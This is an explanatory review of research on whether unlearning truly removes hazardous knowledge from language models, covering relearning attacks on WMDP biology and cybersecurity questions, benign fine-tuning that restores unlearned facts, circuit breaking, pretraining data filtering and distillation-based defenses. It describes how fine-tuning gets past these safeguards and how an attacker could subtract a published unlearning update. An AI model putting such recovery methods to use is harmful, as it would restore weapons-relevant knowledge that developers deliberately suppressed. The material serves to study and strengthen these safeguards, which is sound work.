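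I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The mutual information I measures how much the weights reduce one's uncertainty about Y. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, that uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who could extract the right year from the weights 90% of the time would show that I is at least

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

Nobody can calculate I directly for a real model, since that would mean training it in many imaginary worlds. Accuracy on the held-out facts is a practical substitute. The definition also makes sense only for answers that nobody could guess. After unlearning the exact year the WHO was founded, a model could still use general information about the WHO to rule out a date a million years ago.

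### At least 88% of the accuracy came back

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts:

- Events of the 20th century and their years.
- Questions from MMLU, sorted into broad categories with little in common.
- The biology and computer security questions of WMDP, without near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. This left 785 of 3,260.
- Randomly generated names with random years of birth.

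The model knew the first three sets from pretraining, and the researchers taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. They split each set into five parts of 157 facts. They then trained the model to unlearn the facts with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, choosing the unlearning strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%.

The recovery rate compares two models on the held-out facts:

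R = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For the pretrained facts, R was at least 88% with every method. Accuracy on the held-out years was still high after retraining even when RMU was made strong enough to push accuracy on the retain set down to 25%, the level of guessing. The RMU model that Li and colleagues published with WMDP also regained most of its lost accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on how Deeb and Roger ran the method.

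They also checked whether the test can find knowledge that is certainly present. They taught Llama the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half. The first half must therefore still have contained the birthdays. Accuracy was 98% after teaching, 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on other birthdays. If the original model would also have scored about 98% after retraining,

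R ≈ 83 / 98 ≈ 85%

Guessing among four options scores 25%, and subtracting that from both figures gives 58/73, or 79%. The test missed about a fifth of the hidden birthdays, even though the layers that stored them had not changed since the model learned them. So a method that removed nothing could still show a recovery rate of 88%.

### Practice at the test format, and guessing

Deeb and Roger unlearned plain statements but used multiple-choice questions for both retraining and testing, so the model might have scored better partly because it had practised that format. They divided its score by the original model's score after the same retraining, which is meant to correct for this. As another control, they retrained a Llama model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, about 6 points above chance. Luck could explain that gap, because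 the score is the best of many measurements on a small set of questions.

Unlike random birthdays, real exam questions often contain clues to the answer. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) looked at the WMDP computer security questions on which retraining raised accuracy. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of them, compared with 14% of the other questions, so some of the apparent recovery is probably the model learning to choose long answers.

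The recovery rate doesn't fully correct for such tricks. Suppose that retraining teaches any model enough of them to score 45%, and that the original model scores 65% after retraining. A model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 45/65, or 69%. The historical years are better evidence because these tricks are less useful there. The options for Juan Carlos were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, and neither their length nor general knowledge of the period helps much.

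*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that only 40% to 47% of the WMDP answers that models recovered after fine-tuning seemed genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. For one method, accuracy on MMLU also rose, so the model had probably improved in general.

The question format can also make unlearning look more effective than it is. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), researchers trained a vision-language model on science questions with the answer options in several orders, then unlearned some of the questions in their original order. Of the unlearned questions that the model then got wrong in that order, it answered 25% correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for a model trained without those questions. On a second set of questions, the figures were nearly equal, at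 9% and 7%. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) likewise reports that a model can stop answering particular forms of a question while keeping the knowledge.

### Facts taught by fine-tuning are easier to remove

The random birthdays gave a very different result from the pretrained facts, with a recovery rate below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, the unlearned models also scored below 35%, not much better than the model that had never learned the birthdays. Both methods seem to have removed most of what the model had learned in fine-tuning. RMU did not, and its recovery rate stayed high.

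Ren and colleagues classify training on wrong answers as a way to suppress knowledge and gradient difference as a way to remove it. Here the two methods did about equally well on the birthdays and about equally badly on the pretrained facts. The source of the knowledge predicted the outcome better than whether the method was designed to suppress or remove it.

In the first version of the study, retraining recovered the birthdays too. A reviewer's question then led Deeb and Roger to notice that a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the result reversed when they replaced the duplicates. It isn't clear why a few duplicates made so much difference. Roger warns that the contrast with pretrained facts comes from a single dataset, though it was consistent across several runs.

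In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied two models that process both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared real faces and landmarks, which the models already knew, with invented people and landmarks, which the models learned by fine-tuning. During unlearning with NPO, performance on the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones fell much more slowly. The average over eight methods showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

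Chew and colleagues did not retrain the models after unlearning, so they measured how fast the answers disappeared but not whether the knowledge was gone. They used LoRA both to teach the invented facts and to unlearn them. A small low-rank update may be unusually easy for another to cancel, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results.

They also give a mathematical argument for why pretrained knowledge should be harder to remove. Let γ be how far the model's score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall, and K the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights. The weights then have to move a distance of at least γ/K. Suppose that moving them a distance r lowers the score on other knowledge by at least μr²/2 − ε₀r, where μ measures how entangled the two kinds of knowledge are and ε₀ how much room the other knowledge had to improve. As long as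 ε₀ is small enough, the loss is at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K > 0

Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes the knowledge that fine-tuning added, without losing any earlier knowledge. The argument depends mostly on the assumption about entanglement, which the researchers themselves call strong. Restoring the old weights is also an option only for someone who still has them, and that person doesn't need an unlearning method. Still, it shows that a good solution exists for fine-tuned facts, even if a particular method doesn't reach it.

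These results fit Wen and Zhang's earlier finding that later training destroyed edited facts much more easily than pretrained ones. In both cases, the facts added to the model last were the easiest to lose.

### What benchmarks of invented facts can measure

This is a problem for some of the most widely used unlearning benchmarks. TOFU teaches a model facts about fictitious authors and then tests whether a method can make it forget some of them. *PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU, MUSE and MLLMU-Bench all test only knowledge that the model gained by fine-tuning. A method can do well on them by undoing a recent and fairly shallow change, so a high score is little evidence of how it would affect hazardous biology that the model learned from thousands of documents in pretraining.

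Measurements inside the models support this concern. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that most unlearning runs on TOFU, and those on the news part of MUSE, caused almost no measurable structural change. It suggests that removing the traces of one fine-tuning run may not require much change. Results also depend on how the model was first taught the facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), facts learned from several paraphrases were easier to unlearn than facts learned from a single description.

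Some tests on invented facts retrain the model on the same facts it unlearned, so they measure how well the model resists being taught them again and can't distinguish hidden facts from removed ones. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a new method that slowed the return of TOFU facts in such a test.

Benchmarks of invented facts are still useful when the unwanted data entered through fine-tuning, as when a company must delete customer records it trained a model on. Even then, good scores don't guarantee removal. RMU left the fine-tuned birthdays recoverable, and the science questions that came back in a different order also tested fine-tuned knowledge.

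### Newer methods give back much less

Deeb and Roger tested methods from 2024 or earlier, and their result no longer describes the best available ones. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Each cell in the table gives the average probability (%) that the model assigns to the right option for unlearned facts, before and after retraining on other facts. Guessing scores about 25.

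| Method | Years | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | 64.0 | 57.6 |
| RMU | 33.0 → 64.3 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 |
| MLP breaking | 27.0 → 51.5 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 32.7 → 39.4 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 30.9 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

RMU did about as badly on the years as it had in 2024. Retraining brought the model back to 94% of the original score, or 91% after subtracting 25 points for guessing. With the same subtraction, the figure for the combination in the last row is only 14%. These are not true recovery rates, because the researchers did not report how the original model scores after retraining. That baseline matters because retraining can do more than restore unlearned facts. One model that had unlearned the biology questions by gradient ascent scored 69.0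 after retraining, 5 points above the original model, so it must have learned something new about the questions or the format.

MLP breaking trains the feed-forward layers to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones. The two additions, CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) and MCU (minor component unlearning), are based on the idea that ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse because it can damage what facts share and leave the specific part of each fact intact. For example, it can make "Paris" a less likely answer to a question about the capital of France by damaging the model's general knowledge of capitals. Sondej and Yang found that a step that unlearns Paris as the capital of France also unlearns Madrid as the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. Retraining on other facts repairs the shared part, and the answers return.

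CIR therefore takes the directions that many texts share out of the activations and gradients before it computes each weight update. MCU takes them out of the activations when it computes the loss. Xiao and colleagues support this with a simplified model of training, in which the share of a change that retraining reverses along one direction is roughly

1 − exp(−cσ²t)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, t is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. Retraining that reverses 99% of the change along a direction with variance 100 would reverse less than 5% of the change along a direction with variance 1. Ordinary unlearning makes most of its changes along the high-variance directions.

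Sondej and Yang go further and argue that unlearning lasts if it does almost no damage to the model's general performance. In their 50 runs, retraining reversed only the unlearning that took place after the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They blame Deeb and Roger's poor results on a looser limit of 5%, although that limit applied to accuracy, not loss. The later results don't fit this rule. With MLP breaking and CIR, loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1% in the computer security runs, yet retraining restored 17 points. With MCU added, loss rose by 1% in the runs on years, but retraining restored only 5 points.

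The ranking of the newest methods is still uncertain. A fifth of the WMDP questions in these tests is only about 29 questions on biology and 41 on computer security, so gaps of a few points mean little. Xiao and colleagues also chose one of MCU's settings by how well the model resisted retraining, which probably inflates its results. Their full results contradict their claim that the combination in the last row had the smallest gains from retraining on all three datasets. On computer security, replacing MCU with an older technique, sharpness-aware minimization, reduced the gain from 5.7 points to 2.3.

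MCU's low scores after retraining are harder to interpret because it deliberately makes its changes where training on other facts can't easily reverse them. The facts could be gone, or they could be better hidden. This is close to the case in which Deeb and Roger expected their test to fail, with each fact hidden separately. Xiao and colleagues ran a stronger test by training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on the other facts. The scores stayed low, at 28.7 on computer security and 28.0 on biology. This makes hidden knowledge less likely but doesn't rule it out, because methods that seemed to resist fine-tuning have failed before. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from a model protected by one such method, RepNoise, after trying a wider range of training settings.

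## Which later training data bring unlearned knowledge back

Deeb and Roger wanted to expose hidden knowledge, so they retrained the model on facts from the same set as the ones they tested. A company that fine-tunes a model to write product descriptions will probably use data that contain nothing like the forget set. Researchers disagree about whether unlearning survives that kind of fine-tuning and about which data are likely to bring the knowledge back.

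### Related topics or more training?

The first explanation was that unlearned knowledge returns when the later training data covers the same topic. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The descriptions contained facts such as Harry's date of birth but none of the passage, yet the model reproduced the passage afterwards.

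BLUR, a benchmark from much the same group, sorted relearning data into three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, the most relevant text was about Harry, the next was about wizards and magic, and the least relevant was "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text. More relevant text brought back more of the unlearned knowledge.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two flaws in this comparison. BLUR trained the model for one pass through each dataset, so the larger datasets gave it more weight updates. BLUR also measured recovery only at the end of the pass, although recovery rises and falls during training. In one run on hazardous knowledge, the dataset at the middle level of relevance overtook the most relevant one after two updates.

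Yoon and colleagues therefore trained on every dataset for the same number of updates, measured recovery after each update and kept the highest score for each dataset. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared. Lorem ipsum brought back about as much of the Harry Potter trivia as text about Harry did.

That last result may partly reflect the measure, which was how much of the original model's wording returned. Gradient ascent can make a model write gibberish. If further training gets it to write ordinary sentences again, its answers will share more words with the original model's answers, even when the facts in them are wrong.

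### The same question about someone else

TOFU, which has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, allows a stricter test because the answer can be a name. Yoon and colleagues took a Llama 2 7B chat model trained on all 200 and made it unlearn ten of those authors. They then asked for the ten authors' full names, giving details such as a place and date of birth, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact name.

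They compared two sets of relearning data. The topical set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as what genre they wrote in. The other set asked for full names in nearly the same words as the test, but for authors the model was supposed to remember. To measure how alike two sentences are, they used

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. "Born" and "barn" score 0.75. On average, the name questions scored 0.4513 against the test questions, and the topical set scored 0.2349.

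The name questions restored more than the topical ones after all three unlearning methods:

- **Gradient ascent.** After 50 unlearning steps, the topical set restored no names at all, while the name questions restored some within a few updates.
- **NPO.** The name questions again restored more.
- **SCRUB**, which pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close elsewhere, suppressed the names soonest. The name questions then restored them completely.

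A model that had never been trained on the ten authors could not name any of them after either kind of training, so the names must already have been in the unlearned models.

This is good evidence that related topics are not necessary. It is weaker evidence that sentence form matters, because the name questions shared both their wording and their task with the test. Both required the model to go from a description to a name. The topical questions mostly went from a name to a fact, and language models that learn a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. A better control would ask for the other authors' names in very different words. If the unlearned names still came back, the task would matter more than the form.

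Yoon and colleagues also use their similarity score to reinterpret BLUR, but the scores are too close together to explain much. Text about Harry scored 0.1894 for similarity to the Harry Potter questions, and Lorem ipsum scored 0.1818, so a score near 0.18 seems to be what any two unrelated texts get. On BLUR's other two benchmarks, similarity falls in the same order as relevance, so we can't tell which of them explains the results.

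### Unlearning the sentence and leaving the name

Yoon and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly attacks the part of the answer that many examples share. They divided each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, the name itself. They then computed

loss ratio = average loss on the template / average loss on the keyword

The ratio rose throughout unlearning, so the model was losing the template faster than the name. Later training on similar questions restored the template, and the name then returned too. The researchers also compared the weight updates that each dataset would cause in the unlearned model. Updates from the name questions were much closer in direction to those from training on the unlearned answers than updates from the topical set were.

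Their remedy is to have GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that they no longer share one template. This lowered the similarity between the forget set and the name questions from 0.4513 to 0.2241. The loss ratio settled near 1, and after 50 steps of gradient ascent no names came back. The model also forgot the names in fewer steps, which reduced the side effects. Its average score on the 190 authors it was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without paraphrasing.

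Even 0.31 is a poor score, since the model's answers about those authors still shared well under half their wording with the correct answers. The relearning data also kept the original phrasing, while the forget set had been paraphrased and no longer resembled it. Training such a model on varied questions about other authors might recover more.

The TOFU result is a problem for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service. They can reject customers' data about an unlearned person, but they can hardly reject every dataset that contains questions about people's names. LoRA doesn't avoid the problem. In these experiments, it restored the names faster than full fine-tuning did, though with a learning rate 50 times as high.

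### Opposite results for unrelated text

Most fine-tuning data will differ from the forget set in both topic and form. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports that training on such data undoes unlearning almost completely, but *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it restores none of the unlearned knowledge. Both studies used the WMDP questions on biology and computer security.

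| | Doshi and Stickland | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning methods | RMU and LLMU | RAd and RAb, two relatives of RMU |
| Models | Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B | Zephyr-7B |
| Unrelated text | OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages | WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles |
| Amount of training | 1,000 updates, though 100 were usually enough | 5 to 1,000 texts, three passes, one text per update |
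| Retain set for WMDP | WikiText | WikiText |
| Recovery | Almost complete | None |

LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. RMU drives the model's activations on forget texts towards a fixed point. RAd adds a fixed direction to the model's original activations on those texts, and RAb removes a direction from them.

Doshi and Stickland found that training on OpenWebText restored Llama 3's accuracy on WMDP biology after unlearning. RMU had lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 10.8%, and the training raised it to 72.0%. With LLMU, the training raised it from 3.0% to 72.7%. Guessing scores 25%, so both unlearned models must often have failed to choose an option. When the unlearned LLMU model did choose, it was right 59% of the time, so much of its recovery came from answering again. The unlearned RMU model was right only 30% of the time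 when it answered, so its recovery is harder to explain that way.

The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Dang and colleagues made 3,000 updates in three passes over 1,000 texts, three times as many updates as Doshi and Stickland, and used LoRA with a fairly high learning rate.

Their choice of text is a likelier explanation. WikiText was also their retain set, so unlearning had already trained the model to keep its activations on such text unchanged, and more training on WikiText would then change the model little. OpenWebText was new to the unlearned models, and RMU had made Llama 3 worse at predicting it (perplexity, where lower is better, rose from 13.6 to 16.5). OpenWebText is also a broad collection of web pages, some of which are probably about viruses or hacking, so it is probably not entirely unrelated to the unlearned knowledge.

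Earlier experiments by Łucki and colleagues, cited by Doshi and Stickland, count against this explanation because training on a few unrelated examples almost completely undid unlearning. Dang and colleagues took their fine-tuning test from that work. The unlearning methods may therefore matter as well. Training the RAd models on OpenWebText and the RMU models on WikiText would show whether the text or the method made the difference.

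Dang and colleagues recovered the knowledge by training on a small number of general biology papers. The forget set also consisted of biology papers, so the two shared a style as well as a subject. The result seems to support the older view that topic matters, but the shared style could also explain it.

Training on one unlearned topic can also bring back knowledge of another. In a model unlearned with RAd using a random direction, training on five computer security texts from the forget set raised biology accuracy from 26.8% to 58.1%, close to the original 63.9%. The researchers had unlearned both subjects together using the same direction, and undoing the change for one apparently undid most of it for the other. When RAd used a direction associated with truthfulness, the same five texts raised biology accuracy only from 29.7% to 34.3%.

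### The directions that change first

Several of these results may have a common cause. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, those along which a model's activations vary most from text to text, and that retraining easily reverses those changes.

They ran the forget set through Llama 3.1 8B, collected the outputs of the feed-forward layers and used principal component analysis to order the directions by variance. A few directions accounted for most of the variance, and the rest formed a long tail of minor ones. For each direction v, they then calculated how much of the unlearning a later round of training reversed:

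recovery = ⟨h_unlearned − h_retrained, v⟩ / ⟨h_unlearned − h_original, v⟩

Here h is the activation vector at each stage, and the brackets measure how far a change goes along v. A value of 1 means full reversal. Recovery was often above 0.9 along the dominant directions and much lower along the minor ones.

The paper's simplified model of training predicts that retraining reverses a share 1 − exp(−cσ²t) of the change unlearning makes along a direction, where σ² is the variance along that direction. It also predicts that the size of the change is roughly proportional to σ.

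For example, two directions might have variances 9 and 1, and unlearning might change the activations by 3 units along the first and 1 unit along the second. If ct is 0.3, retraining reverses 93% of the first change and 26% of the second, leaving 0.20 and 0.74 units. Retraining therefore removes about three quarters of the total change, and most of what remains is along the second direction, where unlearning had changed the activations less.

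This prediction assumes that the retraining data share their dominant directions with the forget set. That is very likely in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, which retrained on part of the forget set. Whether it holds for ordinary fine-tuning data is unknown, and the answer would help explain which data are risky. A template that appears in every answer probably produces a dominant direction, whereas each name appears in only a few answers and is less likely to. If so, the findings on TOFU would be a special case. Nobody has tested this by measuring the directions in Yoon and colleagues' models.

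### Answers that the model no longer gives but could

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers an explanation based on the model's outputs. It models how fine-tuning changes the probability q that a model behaves as intended. Applied to unlearning, q is the probability that the model withholds the fact. Unlearning raises q, but it may hardly change what the model would say in the rare cases where it reveals the fact. Later training can bring back that remaining distribution of answers.

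Two forces then act on q. The driving force comes from the new data and lowers q if training on those data affects the revealing answers more than the withholding ones, even if the data never mention the fact. This depends on how similar the weight updates from the new data are to those from the answers. Yoon and colleagues found that the updates from their name questions were very similar to those from the unlearned answers. The theory leaves open whether topic or form makes updates similar, although Huang and colleagues use related topics as their example.

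The rebound force depends on how varied the model's answers are. In the simplest version, for a single token, it is

−q·C_withhold + (1 − q)·C_reveal

where C is the sum of the squared probabilities within each group of answers. C is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. Suppose that q is 0.9 and there is only one way to reveal the fact. If the model always withholds it with the same refusal, the force is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, a strong pull back towards the fact. With ten equally likely ways to withhold it, the force is −0.09 + 0.1, or about zero. This would fit another of Yoon and colleagues' findings, that models trained to refuse instead of unlearn were far more vulnerable to the name questions.

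Huang and colleagues tested the theory on safety training, misaligned behaviour and the sentiment of generated text, but not on unlearning. Models given safety training on less varied examples lost that safety faster, even when they were later trained on ordinary instructions. Models also relearned a behaviour faster if they had trained on it for longer before losing it.

The researchers call their explanation of benign relearning a candidate and limit it to knowledge that the model learned by fine-tuning and to methods that act on token probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO. This excludes RMU, which acts on activations. The explanation therefore can't settle the conflict over WMDP, where the knowledge came from pretraining and most of the methods act on activations. It also assumes a limited amount of supervised fine-tuning, during which the similarities between updates stay roughly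 stable.

### Moving the change to minor directions

If training restores the dominant directions first, unlearning should last longer when it avoids them. Minor component unlearning (MCU) avoids them by removing the average activation and the top few principal components before computing the loss. MCU alone usually helps little, as Xiao and colleagues' results for RMU show. The table gives accuracy (%) on unlearned facts after retraining on other facts from the same set.

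| Method | Computer security | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 43.3 | 39.5 | 33.7 |

CIR, which removes shared directions from the weight updates, works better than MCU on the historical years, but on the hazardous topics neither technique achieves much alone. MCU may need CIR because its restriction applies to the loss and not to the final update, so its weight changes can still affect the dominant directions.

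The researchers also found that the choice of directions matters. Starting from MLP breaking with CIR, they removed the top 32 directions, 32 from the middle of the ranking, or 32 random ones. Only removing the top directions made a difference on computer security, where the score rose by 5.7 points during retraining, compared with 17.4 for the middle directions, 17.7 for the random ones and 17.0 for CIR without any removal.

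The rises exaggerate that difference. The model without the top directions started at 25.9, while the other two started below 20, so part of their rise only brought them up to 25, the score expected from guessing. The final scores were 31.6, 36.9 and 37.6. The method can also be sensitive to the number of directions removed. On biology, the score rose by 16.4 points when two directions were removed and by only 2.9 when four were removed, compared with 7.6 with CIR alone.

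### Training for flatness or invariance

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to make unlearning last without choosing particular directions. At each step it finds a small change to the weights that would undo the unlearning as much as possible, then trains the model to keep the knowledge suppressed even with that change. If L is the unlearning loss, SAM looks for weights θ that minimise

max L(θ + δ), over all changes δ no larger than ρ

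SAM should leave the weights in a flat region, where small changes in any direction make little difference. But later fine-tuning can move the weights further than ρ, where SAM provides no guarantee. Xiao and colleagues found that its benefits were inconsistent and that it often weakened the model's other abilities.

Training for invariance is a more targeted version of the same idea. During unlearning, the developer would simulate fine-tuning on several ordinary tasks and penalise any solution that this fine-tuning disturbs. This makes sense if the later tasks resemble the simulated ones, but the conflicting findings on WikiText and OpenWebText suggest that a representative sample may be hard to choose.

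### Applying the unlearning again

A developer can also accept that fine-tuning will weaken unlearning and repair it afterwards. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, propose a method called K-FADE whose update can be stored and reused. It computes

δ = ηG⁻¹g

where g is the direction that most quickly raises the loss on the forget set, η sets the step size, and G measures how much each change to the weights would disturb the model's predictions on the retain set. Suppose there are two weights, g is (1, 1), and changing the first weight is 100 times as disruptive as changing the second. With η = 1, the update is (0.01, 1), which leaves the first weight almost alone. For the same expected effect on the forget set, it causes about 25 times less disturbance than an equal change to both weights.

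In a real model, G has too many entries to store, so K-FADE approximates it with smaller matrices for each layer. In Zephyr-7B, eight K-FADE steps lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.3% to 30.1% and on computer security from 44.7% to 27.7%. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. On ordinary instructions, the model's predictions changed about half as much as after RMU (a KL divergence of 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053).

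Fine-tuning on various datasets still weakened the unlearning. The repair adds the stored change to the fine-tuned model:

repaired = fine-tuned + (unlearned − base)

This is the same arithmetic as Nutter and colleagues' grafting, but with an unlearning update instead of a planted belief. McKinney and colleagues report that K-FADE's update often worked in the fine-tuned model and consistently transferred better than updates from other methods. The formula assumes that fine-tuning starts from the base model, so the update is added only once. If the model had been unlearned before fine-tuning, adding the update would apply it a second time, on top of whatever remained of the first.

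Re-applying the update takes almost no compute, since it is only an addition, but whoever controls the weights has to do it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can add the update before it serves each one, though it can't make people who download the weights do the same. If the company published the update for honest users to apply, an attacker could subtract it from the weights.

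## Knowledge kept out of pretraining compared with knowledge removed afterwards

Such repairs would be unnecessary if a model had never learned the hazardous knowledge, because later training would have nothing to uncover. To measure the difference, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models, some on ordinary data and others on the same data with most of the text related to biological threats removed.

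### What the filters removed

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific and instructional text. To decide what to remove, the researchers used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had picked out from the research papers in WMDP's biology forget set.

The strong filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which came to 8.4% of the main pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final mixture. In one test the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The weak filter therefore ran the flagged documents in the final mixture through a small classifier and removed only about 5% of that mixture. Even the most thorough filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

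For comparison, the researchers applied a safeguard called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model after training. This method trains small LoRA adapters at several layers to keep activations on harmless text unchanged and make activations on hazardous text perpendicular to their original direction. Some versions also used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

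### A test that is harder to guess

WMDP's biology questions are a poor test of whether a model lacks knowledge, because it can often guess the answer. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when they were given only the four options, without the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three got right this way, which left 868. They also made a version that gives the model only the question and compares the probabilities it assigns to the four answers. The table gives accuracy (%) on both versions and on MMLU.

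| Model | Guessable questions removed | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored about the same as chance (25%). They still scored 49% and 57% on the 405 discarded questions, which is why the stricter tests matter. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 to 18 points above chance on the two stricter versions, so the filters had fairly little knowledge to keep out.

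Filtering might also have removed practice at answering multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them is probably due to a difference in knowledge.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated and related text

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WikiText, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training. Dang and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on WikiText restored none of the removed knowledge after RAd and RAb, so whether it undoes unlearning must depend on the unlearning method or on how the developer applied it.

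The harder test trained the models on two passes through the forget set itself, about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 updates, more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after training. Because the forget set contains the missing knowledge, training on it could teach that knowledge to a model that never had it. The WikiText result is therefore better evidence of whether the filtered models had the knowledge to begin with.

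O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 updates is not a lot, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect the real obstacle to be getting good training data. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 making the WMDP datasets and questions.

None of these models went through formal instruction tuning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) partly fills that gap with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After instruction tuning, the largest filtered models still scored around chance on two medical exams. A model also doesn't seem to need medical knowledge to learn to refuse medical questions. Models trained with a filter that removes single tokens instead of whole documents learned this better than an unfiltered model did.

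### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the abstracts, and a filtered model with circuit breaking resisted a wider range of attacks than a model with either defense alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning on the topic combined with an abstract in the prompt. Adding false biology documents to the filtered data didn't help either.

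Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Models pretrained without toxic text don't reliably resist later attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up a general tendency from almost any text.

The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions on one narrow subject, given to models that are small by current standards. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer with a finished base model would have to pay for pretraining again.

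### Training a new network on the unlearned model's answers

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that takes less compute than retraining from scratch on filtered data. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers normally use it to make models that are smaller or take less compute to run.

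The researchers began with an idealised case. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English only, with Korean as the unwanted knowledge. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the outputs hardly differed. The bilingual model now appeared to have unlearned Korean perfectly, but when fine-tuned on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialised model trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

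This is unusually clear evidence of masking, because the two students gave nearly the same outputs and differed mainly in their starting weights. It also means that nobody can prove from a model's answers alone that an unlearning method removed the knowledge, however closely those answers match the answers of a model that never had it.

In practice nobody has the English-only model, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to make the teacher and then distilled it into a new network. The student relearned much more slowly than the teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student learns from the teacher's outputs rather than its weights, so it can pick up only the knowledge that still affects those outputs, but it also picks up the teacher's faults. In an arithmetic test where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, the teacher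 made with RMU kept some of those skills and lost many of the wanted ones, and its student was less robust than the others.

Distilling into a fresh network costs a large part of a pretraining run. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO, and it sets the student's starting weights to

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, and α and β are settings. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a little noise. A larger α destroys more of what unlearning had hidden, but the repair then takes longer. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of perfect filtering for 60% to 80% of the compute, and the developer had to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

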